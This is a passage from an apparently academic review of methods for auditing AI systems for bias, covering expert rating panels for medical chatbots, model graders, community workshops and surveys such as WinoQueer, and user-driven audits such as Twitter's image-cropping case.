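The gap between the professional groups was not consistent across question sets. Across all the EquityMedQA sets, equity experts reported bias in 12.6% of answers and physicians in 14.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on individual sets, equity experts more often found inaccuracy and lack of inclusion in answers to the questions about US health disparities, while physicians reported more bias in answers to the 661 machine-written questions, the largest set.

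Individual raters' habits may explain part of this. Outside the mixed set, most answers had only one rater from each group, and the work was unevenly spread. One physician rated 3,006 items and one equity expert rated 2,783, so a few strict or lenient raters could shift their group's rate.

In pairwise comparisons, the equity experts saw a difference in bias more often than the physicians did. On ordinary health questions, the equity experts judged Med-PaLM 2 less biased than its predecessor 19.3% of the time and more biased 2.0% of the time. The physicians almost always declared a tie, judging it less biased 2.9% of the time and more biased 1.1% of the time.

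Consumers reported the most bias, though experts might be expected to notice more. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that consumers brought a wider range of perspectives, but may also have reported bias as a precaution when they lacked the knowledge to judge. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because there are no correct ratings to compare against. Consumers do not seem to have been careless, since they spent a median of 13.1 minutes on three answers, while experts spent just over a minute per answer.

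Ratings differed even more by age than by profession. People aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, and people aged 65 or over in 22%. A panel of retired people could therefore report bias about a third as often as a panel of students rating the same model. Black consumers reported bias in 59% of their ratings and white consumers in 37%. This difference remained significant after adjusting for age and gender, although only 33 Black people took part. Men and women did not differ significantly.

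### How far the experts agreed

Agreement within each group on whether an answer was biased was poor. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level, was 0.09 for the physicians, 0.12 for the equity experts and 0.02 for the consumers.

These scores can look surprising, because any two physicians gave the same verdict on about 87% of the answers. But if each physician had flagged 7.8% of answers at random, two of them would still have agreed on

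0.078² + 0.922² ≈ 0.856,

or 86% of answers. Alpha measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

(0.869 − 0.856) / (1 − 0.856) ≈ 0.09.

The equity experts agreed less often, on about 70% of answers, but they also flagged more answers, so chance alone would produce agreement on only 66%. Randolph's kappa, a different statistic, assumes 50% chance agreement on any yes-or-no question and gives 0.74 for the physicians and 0.40 for the equity experts. The choice of statistic can therefore make the same ratings look respectably consistent or nearly random.

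In the first step of the counterfactual rubric, raters decided whether the ideal answers to two questions should differ. Equity experts agreed no better than chance (alpha −0.07), while physicians did somewhat better (0.28). Raters who disagree at this step then judge bias by different standards.

Akhras and colleagues tried to prevent such disagreement by holding a training session for their three palliative care physicians. They wrote 100 provocative questions and 84 counterfactual pairs, and all three physicians graded every answer. Agreement was still poor. On the counterfactual pairs, 26% of ratings reported bias, but at least one physician flagged 57% of pairs and a majority flagged 15%. Three people who each flagged 26% of pairs at random would produce almost the same pattern:

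at least one flag: 1 − 0.74³ ≈ 60%

a majority: 3 × 0.26² × 0.74 + 0.26³ ≈ 17%

Akhras and colleagues defend the 57% figure as a cautious estimate, arguing that any answer a trained clinician considers biased deserves concern. That is a good reason to read each flagged answer, but a weak one for reporting 57% as the model's rate of bias, since the figure would rise with every physician added. The results for the provocative questions are firmer, because 55% of the answers were flagged by at least one physician, well below the 70% that random flagging at the same overall rate would produce.

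The written comments are more useful than the rates. In the opioid example, one physician was "unsure about why the Hispanic patient's response referenced fears of addiction". A developer can check that objection against the two answers without knowing how many other raters would have raised it.

### Known errors that the panels missed

Pfohl and colleagues had one partial check on whether their raters could find real problems. Physicians in an earlier study had written nine questions about false beliefs about race in medicine, such as the myth that skin thickness differs by race. Five physicians and five equity experts rated Med-PaLM 2's answers to them.

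When raters judged the skin answer on its own, only one in each group of five reported bias. Most raters also reported no bias in answers that recommended kidney function formulas with an adjustment for Black patients, although newer recommended formulas leave race out. No answer was flagged by more than three of five raters. Pfohl and colleagues concluded that their procedure may under-report bias, perhaps because raters were tired or had too many concepts to keep in mind.

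The new rubric probably did help raters detect more bias than the old single question, because they reported much more of it in answers to the same kinds of questions. But the two sets of ratings aren't fully comparable, since raters in the earlier evaluations scored bias as one of 12 qualities, while the new raters scored only bias and may have marked some merely poor answers as biased. An expert may also lack knowledge of the group in question, as the Chicago project's students did with gang signs. All nine members of the panel that helped design the rubric were based in the United States, and Pfohl and colleagues say that other regions need their own rubrics and specialised raters.

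### What a panel costs

Physicians took a median of only 1.09 minutes to rate each item, and equity experts took 1.16. At that rate, the roughly 16,000 expert ratings would have taken about 300 hours, excluding time spent designing the rubrics, recruiting the experts and writing the questions. Even at this pace, the team found it infeasible to have several people rate every answer.

Slower procedures let raters correct one another. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, six Kenyan family physicians who had rated language models before attended an orientation and discussed unclear ratings before the full evaluation. They scored 11 qualities, including avoidance of demographic bias.

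In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), six Rwandan clinicians used 11 criteria to score answers to community health workers' questions. They worked in two teams, each with two raters and a supervisor, and the raters met to discuss any scores more than one point apart. Each clinician earned about $9.17 per response. At that price, one rating for every EquityMedQA example would cost about $42,000, and specialists in richer countries would charge more.

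### Can a model replace the panel?

Williams and colleagues also gave the rubric to five language models, the most expensive of which cost about $0.12 per response. Other studies had already found that model graders can match clinicians in rating general quality. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) reports that in MedHELM, a set of medical tests, a group of models agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a model's scores were within one point of clinicians' in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on the quality scored. But MedHELM's raters scored only accuracy, completeness and clarity, and PatientAgentBench's six qualities did not include bias.

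Williams and colleagues included demographic bias among the 11 criteria on which they compared models' ratings with clinicians'. They counted a model as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, met this standard on four criteria, and a weighted combination of models met it on five. None met it on demographic bias, where the models gave nearly every response a perfect score, including responses in which the clinicians saw bias.

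The models agreed with one another more than the clinicians did (average kappa 0.53 compared with 0.32), but agreement between models and clinicians averaged 0.22. Agreement among models is therefore not evidence that their grades are correct. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found the same with four newer models, and using more models did not make the results more valid. All four were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians about whether answers expressed enough uncertainty.

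The Rwandan result is limited because Williams and colleagues tested 2025 models with one simple prompt and four scored examples. They expect that local guidelines or explained examples might narrow the gap. The clinicians also agreed on their scores through discussion, which makes the target easier to define than the differing opinions of Google's raters, but the agreed scores are not necessarily correct.

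Models do much better when the question about bias is narrow. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), a model judged whether each of 720 answers favoured a privileged group, a marginalised group or neither, and matched the human label 98.8% of the time. The model had to recognise bias to score this well, because the human label was "neither" for only 415 of the answers. High agreement can be misleading when bias is rare, as in Google's mixed set, where a grader that passed everything would have matched the physicians' majority verdict 98% of the time. The study's weakness is that one person, an author of the study, supplied all the human labels.

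Outside medicine, *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that a model's bias scores differed from people's about as much as people's scores differed from each other. This suggests that a model can stand in for an average participant. It is weaker evidence that a model can stand in for an expert, because experts are useful for seeing what an average participant would miss.

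Current evidence supports using models to grade general quality and narrowly defined forms of bias, but not to replace experts in judging bias as a whole. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of models' clinical second opinions, recommends checking a model grader against physicians separately for each criterion. A good average across 11 criteria could otherwise hide complete failure on the one that concerns fairness.

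Experts can also write the grading criteria before grading starts. For HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical test conversations, physicians wrote criteria for each case, such as naming a medication and its dose, and a model marked each criterion as met or unmet. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 matched expert graders on all 34 criteria that the study assessed. An equity expert could write similar criteria for bias, for instance that an answer must not say Black skin is thicker, a myth that four out of five of Google's experts had not flagged. A model could then check thousands of answers for that myth, though it would miss any myth the criteria didn't cover.

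## Workshops and surveys that turn community knowledge into tests

Some researchers have asked people affected by a system what an audit should look for, instead of leaving the criteria to experts. In a workshop, which follows the tradition of participatory design, a small group examines a system with researchers present. In a community survey, hundreds of people describe harms they have experienced, and researchers turn the answers into test items that a computer can score. Workshops can cover almost any kind of harm but tend to produce a list of concerns or a design. A survey can produce a finished test, though only for harms that fit the test's format.

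### Two tools for health and education

*Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston, 2026) reports on a series of workshops in which 17 people with no AI expertise examined two predictive tools. The participants included patient representatives, teachers and parents, and all of them might use the tools or be affected by their decisions. NHS Scotland uses the first tool, SPARRA, to predict which patients are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The second, a prototype called the School Attachment Monitor, analyses the speech of children aged five to nine to help psychologists understand the children's bonds with their caregivers.

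The participants had to identify each tool's possible impacts, decide how to measure them and suggest what software for such audits should do. They found it easy to identify impacts. According to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), they sometimes raised issues the developers did not seem to have considered. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues also report that participants named impacts missing from current taxonomies of AI harms. Neither claim shows that the impacts actually occur, but the second is firmer because anyone can check a published taxonomy, while what the developers had considered is partly guesswork.

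To find that out, someone has to measure them, and participants found this daunting. Suppose a parent worries that the speech tool will misjudge children who stammer. An auditor would need recordings of such children, an independent judgement of each child's bond with a parent, and a view on how many extra errors are too many. Participants struggled to work out steps like these alone but responded well to step-by-step prompts and examples of metrics others had used. Participants in the Glasgow credit studies had a similar experience, with illustrated cards and a researcher in the room.

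Participants also objected to the form of the audit. The researchers had concentrated on risks and harms, but participants wanted to record benefits too. They felt constrained by having to pass or fail each aspect of a system and asked for a third option. A prediction that someone will soon need hospital care might bring that person earlier help but also cause needless worry, and a single verdict would hide one of these effects. Participants also wanted to know who was running the audit, and thought that affected people should take part from the design stage on.

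The project behind the workshops has since released free audit software for organisations, policymakers and the public, which the University of Glasgow announced in *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026).

### Teachers in Hawai‘i

Public schools in Hawai‘i must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many of their teachers now prepare lessons with chatbots. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two elementary schools on O‘ahu, one of which teaches some classes entirely in Hawaiian. They recruited through a local education organisation and gave each participant a $40 gift card. Participants discussed their own use of AI, reacted to real outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini, and then sketched audit tools that would help them find problems. They did not carry out a full audit.

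Some of the faults they described were plain errors that a bilingual proofreader could count. One teacher asked ChatGPT to organise traditional stories across the school year, and it confused the story of how Māui found the islands with the one in which he catches the sun. Hawaiian text lacked the ʻokina, a letter that marks a glottal stop.

A check of that kind would miss other faults. One sample output was a maths puzzle for ten-year-olds in Honolulu about friends picking pineapples. The puzzle could have correct arithmetic and a local setting, but pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawai‘i, and several participants found the example offensive or shallow. They would have preferred taro, a crop that is part of their pupils' lives.

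ChatGPT's account of Captain Cook's visit to Hawaii shows how an answer can pass a fact-check and still be faulty because of what it omits. In this account, islanders welcomed Cook at first, tensions grew, and he died there in 1779. It left out Cook's attempt to kidnap the island's ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians.

When asked for a modern classroom in Hawai‘i, an image generator drew only children who looked Polynesian. Teachers said the image misrepresented their schools, and one guessed that about 30% of the pupils at their school were white. Others thought the classroom looked like something from the 1980s, as if Hawaiian culture belonged to the past. An auditor who checked for erasure by counting Polynesian-looking children could have rated the same image highly.

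The researchers may have steered these reactions. They opened every session with a short talk on the uses and biases of generative AI, and they had chosen flawed outputs. But they did not tell participants to look for cultural problems, and half the participants said they had already seen biased outputs in their own work.

Some local teachers lacked the relevant knowledge. In the second workshop, some participants saw nothing biased in the pineapple puzzle. That group was also shown a faulty picture of an ʻohe kāpala, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, and had never heard of the object. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another session said that newcomers from the mainland would use such a picture "without thinking twice". A majority vote among teachers could therefore pass the picture, for the same reason that the Chicago students missed gang signs in their labelling. Zhao and colleagues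 propose sending uncertain cases to more experienced members of the community.

The most distinctive design came from the teachers in the Hawaiian-language programme, who wanted a tool that traces who gave a particular reading of a proverb and who taught that person. They explained that a proverb can have several legitimate readings, and that they judge a reading by this line of teachers. Ordinary fact-checking software looks instead for a source that supports a statement. The teachers' tool would be hard to build because much of the information is not online and someone would have to maintain it.

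An hour was enough to produce these ideas partly because members of the team had known the schools for years, and local educators had commented on the sample outputs in two rounds before the workshops began.

### A search engine with a perfect score

Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, define participatory auditing as evaluating a system against standards set by the people who experience its effects rather than by experts. They tried this on search results with 21 people in three two-and-a-half-hour workshops. They recruited participants through posters and mailing lists at the University of Glasgow, and most were students or young professionals.

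The team built a search engine for a copy of English Wikipedia, with two ways of ranking articles. BM25 finds pages that contain the words in the query. MonoT5, a neural model, reorders the first 100 of those pages by meaning. When participants searched for "famous doctor", BM25 returned pages that happened to contain the words, while MonoT5 returned mostly biographies.

A standard measure of ranking quality, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), gives more credit for relevant results near the top. If rel_i is 1 when result i is relevant and 0 when it is not, then

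DCG = Σ_i rel_i / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible order).

If only the first and third of three results are relevant, the DCG is 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best order would put the two relevant results first and score 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the NDCG is 1.5 / 1.63 = 0.92. On "famous doctor", BM25 scored 0.09 and MonoT5 scored 1, the maximum. The formula does not account for whom the biographies are about, so ten relevant biographies at the top score the same whether all ten are of men or five are of men and five of women.

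Participants noticed problems that the score did not measure. One note on MonoT5's results read "All dead? All men?" and added that most of the people were European. An expert auditor who chose to compare gender and region would have found those skews with existing fairness metrics for rankings, which compare how much exposure different groups receive. The participants also had a hint, because the session began with a search for "chemist" in which the group discussed the lack of women and ethnic minorities. The question about whether everyone was dead is better evidence of what participants can add, because an auditor is unlikely to have planned to check for that.

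In the last task, the team tampered with the results. A search for "Tylenol", an American painkiller brand, normally ranked one unrelated biography 17th. The team moved it into the top five by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and summary, because MonoT5 is susceptible to such words. Participants largely accepted the list as genuine, even though they were auditing the system and saw only five results. They became suspicious only after the facilitators prompted them several times to look at individual results.

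Rezk and colleagues attribute this to the trust participants had developed in MonoT5 during the earlier tasks. That fits the participants' comments, but the design cannot confirm it because everyone saw the tasks in the same order. A group that saw the tampered list first might also have missed it, and some people in Glasgow may not have known the brand well. In either case, participants found problems they had learned to look for but missed the tampering, which was unfamiliar to them.

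Most of the participants' requests concerned parts of the system that output metrics don't measure. They wanted to know where the articles came from, how the ranking worked and how to report a bad result. One version of the interface let them filter results and even out the representation of different groups. A participant compared such filters to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

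None of the three workshop studies ended with a test that someone else could run on a different model. To turn the Cook example into such a test, an auditor would have to write questions about Hawaiian history and list the facts a fair answer must include. The teachers could supply the facts, but choosing the questions and the scoring rule is the kind of measurement work the 17 participants found hardest.

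### From survey answers to sentence pairs

Makers of earlier bias benchmarks had usually collected stereotypes from online workers drawn from the general public. Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *WinoQueer*, went to the people the stereotypes are about. Their benchmark tests language models for bias against LGBTQ+ people. They built it as follows:

1. They recruited through university mailing lists, LGBTQ+ groups on Slack and Discord, and social media. The respondents were 295 English-speaking adults who identified as LGBTQ+.
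2. The survey asked which stereotypes or biases had harmed them, first in general and then in connection with their gender, their sexuality and the combination of the two. Harm could mean anything from emotional discomfort to violence or a lost job. Respondents could skip any question.
3. The researchers read every answer and extracted the main harms as 182 predicates, short phrases such as "are sinful" that complete a sentence.
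4. They inserted the predicates into 11 sentence templates with names or pronouns and terms for nine identity groups, including bisexual, asexual and transgender people.
5. They paired each sentence with a copy that names a majority group instead, such as straight or cisgender people (those who are not transgender).

This produced 45,540 pairs, about 250 for each of the 182 predicates. The total makes the test look broader than it is, because the pairs repeat the same 182 claims with different names and wording.

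One pair is "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". The test asks which version a model finds more probable. For models such as BERT, which fill in missing words, a program hides each word that the two sentences share, one at a time, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden word. The score of sentence S is

score(S) = Σ_i log P(u_i | all the other words in S),

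where u_i is the i-th shared word. The published formula also multiplies the sum by 100, which does not change the comparison. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Hidden word | "LGBTQ people are sinful" | "Heterosexual people are sinful" |
|---|---|---|
| people | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| are | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| sinful | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Product | 0.00096 | 0.00040 |
| Score (sum of natural logs) | −6.95 | −7.82 |

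The first sentence scores higher, so this pair counts as stereotypical. The model's bias score is the percentage of pairs that do:

bias score = (100 / N) Σ_k 1{score(S_k) > score(S′_k)},

where S_k is the sentence about LGBTQ+ people in pair k, S′_k is its counterpart and N is the number of pairs. An unbiased model would score 50.

Words in the sum that have nothing to do with the stereotype can decide the result. Suppose the probabilities for the second sentence were 0.90, 0.80 and 0.0015. The model would still give "sinful" a higher probability in the sentence about LGBTQ people, but the second product would be 0.00108 and the pair would count as a preference for the second sentence. The score also counts a slight preference as much as a strong one.

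Models such as GPT-2 predict text from left to right, so the program scores them using the probability of each shared word given only the words before it. This works when the stereotype follows the identity term. But one template reads "I don't like <name> because they are <identity>", and everything before the identity term is the same in both versions, so only the probability of the final full stop can make the two scores differ. Felkner and colleagues warn that their two scoring methods may penalize one type of model more than the other.

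### What WinoQueer found in older models

Felkner and colleagues tested 20 models from seven families, including BERT, GPT-2 and BLOOM. The largest had 7.1 billion parameters, small even in 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. After correcting a bug in their code, they reported an average bias score of 66.5, meaning that the models rated the version about LGBTQ+ people as more likely in roughly two-thirds of pairs. Every model scored above 50, from 55.83 for the medium-sized GPT-2 to 79.83 for the smaller BART model.

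The same medium-sized GPT-2, the best of the 20 overall, scored 97.27 on sentences about asexual people and 27.21 on those about transgender people. It almost always favoured the stereotype about asexual people, but it usually favoured the version about cisgender people over the one about transgender people, and these results partly cancelled out in its average. Earlier benchmarks that treated being LGBTQ+ as a single yes-or-no attribute could not have detected this difference. The survey made the comparison possible by asking people about their particular identities.

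The researchers then gave 16 of the models further training on related text. News articles about LGBTQ+ issues brought the average score down from 66.49 to 57.22. Tweets on LGBTQ+ topics, collected through hashtags that activists and community members use, brought it to 49.52, close to the ideal of 50. But half of the models trained on tweets had fallen below 50, one of them to 36.73, meaning they now attached the stereotypes more readily to straight and cisgender people. Felkner and colleagues say that nobody has defined what a score below 50 means, and that the LGBTQ+ community should help to decide.

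The respondents reported the harms but had no part in that decision or any other after the survey. The researchers, who describe themselves as queer people and allies, chose the predicates, templates and formula. This is close to "consult" on the scale from "consult" to "own". The method's strength is that every stereotype in the test comes from something a person reported.

### Letting a language model read the answers

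Identifying the harms described in hundreds of accounts of abuse takes many hours and is distressing for researchers who belong to the community concerned. Felkner, Thompson and May (2024), in *GPT is Not an Annotator*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo could do this step. They used the WinoQueer survey and a new survey of 203 Jewish respondents, recruited through synagogues, student organisations, social media and personal contacts. They first built a benchmark of antisemitism, WinoSemitism, by hand from the new survey. The same 20 older models averaged 69.03 on it.

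They then gave GPT-3.5-Turbo each survey answer and asked for one stereotype at a time. They prompted it once for each stereotype a person had found in the answer, which gave the model an advantage it would not have in practice. They built a second version of each benchmark from the model's phrases, leaving the templates and identity terms unchanged.

| | LGBTQ+ survey | Jewish survey |
|---|---|---|
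| Respondents | 295 | 203 |
| Sentence pairs, human version | 45,540 | 58,816 |
| Sentence pairs, GPT version | 45,468 | 68,472 |
| Phrases identical to a human one | 5.4% | 18.1% |
| Phrases that reversed the meaning | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| Phrases not found in the answer | 31.3% | nearly 20% |
| Fit between the two versions' bias scores (R²) | 0.14 | 0.73 |

The low rate of identical phrases is the least important result, because two people could also describe the same harm in different words. The researchers therefore read all of GPT's phrases and judged their meaning. Of the phrases from the LGBTQ+ survey, 38% were correct as written and another 22% needed only grammatical correction.

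The invented phrases were repetitive. When GPT-3.5-Turbo could not find a stereotype, it tended to fall back on a few common ones, such as "are promiscuous" for LGBTQ+ people and "are greedy" for Jewish people. These are real stereotypes and belong in a test, but the survey was meant to find ones that researchers couldn't list without asking people. Some specific answers also lost their content. For example, the stereotype that Jews control the US government became "Jews control".

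Reversals of meaning were rarer but more serious. Several lesbian respondents had described men catcalling them, and GPT-3.5-Turbo produced the phrase "Lesbians catcall others", which made the victims the perpetrators. Nearly 30% of its phrases for lesbians reversed the meaning, although, judging by the percentages, this group probably had only 17 phrases or a small multiple of that. A program that compares wording would probably miss such an error, because the reversed phrase shares most of its words with the original statement.

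R² measures how well a straight line predicts the scores on one version from the scores on the other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Scores on the GPT version of WinoQueer barely predict scores on the original, with an R² of 0.14 overall and 0 for sentences about lesbians. The Jewish survey had a higher R² of 0.73, perhaps because more of its answers concerned widely known stereotypes, which GPT-3.5-Turbo would often get right even when relying on its defaults. But that is still too low for an auditor to swap one version for the other.

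The experiment tested only GPT-3.5-Turbo with one style of prompt, and far stronger models have since replaced it. Felkner and colleagues accept that another model might do better, though they expect the quality problems to extend beyond this one. A current model would probably make fewer reversals, but it is harder to guess whether it would still drift towards familiar stereotypes, the error that defeats the purpose of a survey. Repeating the study on the old surveys would not settle this, because the human-made phrases are online and a newer model may have trained on them. A clean test would need new survey answers and people from the community to check the output.

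### Reuse, ageing and leaks

The main argument for a survey benchmark is that it can be reused. Once the 295 people had answered, the researchers could score all 20 models, and then 32 retrained versions of them, without surveying anyone again. Other auditors can run the same pairs on other models. With a workshop, auditors have to start again for each new system unless someone turns the results into a test. The second survey, for which an expert in Jewish studies advised on the questions and names, showed that the method also works with a different community.

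The test's content is fixed when the survey closes, though. Stereotypes and the words for identities change, and Felkner and colleagues hope WinoQueer will change with them. WinoSemitism's survey answers were collected over about ten weeks in late 2023. Models scored in the mid-to-high nineties on its sentences about Israel, Palestine and Zionism, and people surveyed in another year might mention those subjects more or less often.

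The scoring method is also dated. It needs the probability of each word, so it cannot test a model that auditors can only prompt. And it tests whether a model assigns a high probability to an offensive sentence, rather than what a chatbot would tell a user who asked for advice.

A benchmark built from a survey also reflects the views of whoever answered it. WinoQueer's respondents were mostly American and younger than the community as a whole, and too few were Black, Hispanic or Native American. Nearly all of WinoSemitism's respondents were white, and most were Ashkenazi, the branch of Judaism with roots in central and eastern Europe. There were too few answers about particular Jewish groups to report reliable scores for them. In a workshop, the teachers who saw nothing wrong with the pineapple puzzle could argue with those who did, but a benchmark doesn't show that sort of disagreement about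 the predicates it includes. A high score is therefore more informative than a low one, because it shows that a model has absorbed stereotypes that hurt somebody, while a low score may only mean that the survey missed the relevant ones.

Publishing the pairs freely online creates a further risk, because a developer could train a model on them, either deliberately or by collecting web pages in bulk. The experiment with tweets shows how far the score can move even without training on the test itself. A model trained on the pairs could do well on these 182 predicates and still repeat others that the test leaves out. An auditor could guard against this by keeping some predicates private and comparing the model's scores on the public and private sets.

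Some of the Hawaiian teachers were also afraid to put their own teaching resources online, where hostile readers could misuse them. Zhao and colleagues recommend storing reports of bad outputs locally and sharing them only within a trusted community. This would also keep the reports out of training data, but outside auditors would need permission to reuse them, and the teachers disagreed about who should be able to give it. Teachers in one workshop preferred state education officials, those in another wanted no government involvement, and those in a third would have left the decision to each school.

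## Audits carried out by ordinary users

People who use a system every day often find its faults unprompted, before researchers set up a workshop or survey to examine it. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) named this practice in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* and defined it as users detecting, understanding or questioning a system's harmful behaviour during ordinary use. They gathered 15 cases from the news and social media.

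A computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned Persian condolences into "congratulations" when they were addressed to people of certain countries, such as Lebanon. Other users then tried their own examples and found the same error for more nationalities. A company could have tested for this only if someone there had thought to combine that phrase with those countries. Shen and colleagues also recall a team from the Holstein study that spent months on gender and racial bias in an image captioner, then learned after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

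Some of these users were experts. Joy Buolamwini was a researcher who knew how to test facial analysis software, but she came across a fault in it as a user, when it failed to detect her face unless she wore a white mask. She then began the Gender Shades study.

Shen and colleagues divide an everyday audit into four phases: a user notices a problem, the user tells others, the group proposes and tests explanations, and ideally the company fixes it. Many audits stop early, and the amount of publicity a complaint gets doesn't reliably show whether it is right. From 2011, small business owners suspected that the review site Yelp was hiding favourable reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. They compared notes on Yelp's own forums, and the dispute received wide press coverage and led to many lawsuits, which failed for lack of scientific evidence. Guests on Booking.com found that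 giving a hotel the lowest mark on every question gave it a score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could repeat that test, but the guests had no forum and few people heard about it. The site later lowered its minimum score to 1.

The team started from well-known cases and searched news and social media for more, so its 15 examples cannot show how often users' complaints are mistaken or go unheard.

### Twitter's image cropping

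In the best-documented case, Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted screenshots on Twitter (now X) in September 2020 to show that Zoom was failing to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter's preview cropped the wide picture of the two men to show only Madland, who is white. When he swapped the two sides of the picture, the preview still showed only him.

Thousands of people joined in. One user made a tall image with Barack Obama and the US senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie and Obama's blue one might explain the model's choice, so a tester swapped the ties and got the same result. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs.

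The crop relied on a model trained on eye-tracking data to predict where people would look first. It scored every region of a picture and centred the preview on the highest-scoring one. A tiny difference between the scores of two faces could therefore remove one person from the preview.

Twitter had tested the model for bias before releasing it. According to *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), its staff combined two faces in one image, in random order, and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 200 times for each of four pairings (White-Black, White-Indian, White-Asian and male-female) and found no racial or gender bias. After the complaints, the company repeated the test on a larger dataset and reported the results in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). An unbiased model would choose each face in a pair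 50% of the time.

| Pairing | Group favoured | Difference from parity |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Women | 8% |
| Black and white people | White people | 4% |
| Black and white women | White women | 7% |
| Black and white men | White men | 2% |

The original test was too small to find a gap of this size reliably. If white faces really won 54% of the time, a test of 200 pairs would have a margin of error of

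1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.07,

or seven percentage points either way. It would have had only about a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It also never compared Black women with white women, where the racial gap was largest.

The second test confirmed the complaint about race, but the gap was much smaller than the viral posts suggested. If the crop kept the white face 54% of the time, it kept the Black face the other 46%, and people who got that result had less reason to post it. The posts showed that the crop could remove a Black person from a picture and that neither position nor tie colour explained the McConnell example, but they couldn't show how often this happened, because nobody knew how many unremarkable crops had gone unreported.

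Two other complaints did not hold up as general patterns. Some users thought the model favoured men, but it favoured women. Others had noticed previews centred on women's bodies. In January 2019, the preview of a VentureBeat article cut off two women's heads but neither man's. When Twitter examined 100 images each of men and women, about three in every 100 crops were centred away from the head, on things like the number on a sports shirt. But the VentureBeat crop did happen, and a sample of 100 could easily miss a fault that affects one picture in a hundred.

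Twitter concluded that even a perfectly balanced model would stop people from choosing how to present themselves. By May 2021 its phone apps showed photos of standard shapes in full and gave users an accurate preview before they posted.

### From complaints to a bounty

Twitter then published the cropping code and invited outsiders to look for further harms, borrowing from the "bug bounty", in which companies pay people who report security flaws. The competition opened on 30 July 2021 and paid $7,000 in total, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021).

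Bogdan Kulynych won the $3,500 first prize (The Next Web, 2021). His entry found that the model favoured faces that were slim, young and smooth-skinned, with light or warm skin and stereotypically feminine features. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* summarises the next two entries, which found a bias against people with white or grey hair and a preference for English over Arabic script in images. Twitter's retest had already found that the model favoured white people and women, but it covered only race and gender, so it could not have found the biases involving weight, age or script.

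Verő ran a similar test for social class in *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, using the model to crop images from Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs labelled by income. The crop favoured expensive objects but cheap rooms. This mixed pattern would be hard to spot in everyday use because each preview shows only one crop.

Access to the code made these findings possible. Entrants could run the model on as many images as they wanted instead of posting them one by one, so they could measure a preference as well as illustrate it. But this required programming skills, so most of the people who had complained in 2020 could not take part. The competition also came after Twitter had largely stopped using the crop on phones, so the findings were more useful as a warning about similar models than for repairing this one.

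### Who does the work in a public audit

Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, analysed 17,984 tweets about four audits, including the cropping case. The other three concerned:

- **ImageNet Roulette**, an art project that labelled people's photographs with categories from a widely used image dataset, some of them racist or sexist.
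- **Portrait AI**, an app that redrew photographs as 18th-century European paintings and often made people of colour look white.
- **Apple Card**, a credit card that gave the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns.

The team sorted 1,800 tweets by hand according to what each contributed, then trained a classifier, which was 88% accurate, to sort the rest.

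| What the tweet did | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an explanation or a test | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Gave evidence, such as a test result | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Spread news or invited others | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Added social or technical context | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Reacted emotionally | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

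In the cropping case, 10,160 people took part and 94% of them posted only once. About 15% of the tweets proposed an explanation or gave evidence, and most of the others expressed surprise or anger. Li and colleagues argue that these reactions were useful because they drew journalists' and the company's attention to the problem. There was little overlap between the people who posted most and those whose posts spread furthest, many of whom had large followings.

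Cases in which users posted more evidence did not necessarily get a stronger response. Portrait AI had the highest share of tweets with evidence, although many of those users were only sharing their portraits. The app received little press coverage, and its developer added an apology to the app's description without fixing the problem. Few Apple Card tweets contained evidence, but celebrities joined the complaint, and New York's financial regulator announced an investigation within days.

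The regulator eventually found no illegal discrimination against women and blamed poor management of the Apple Card's launch, though some critics rejected the regulator's methods as inadequate. The tweets could not have settled the question either way, because couples who received equal limits had little reason to mention it and those who complained could not see the lender's records. Anyone could upload a picture to Twitter, but testing Apple Card required a couple to apply for credit, which could affect their credit ratings.

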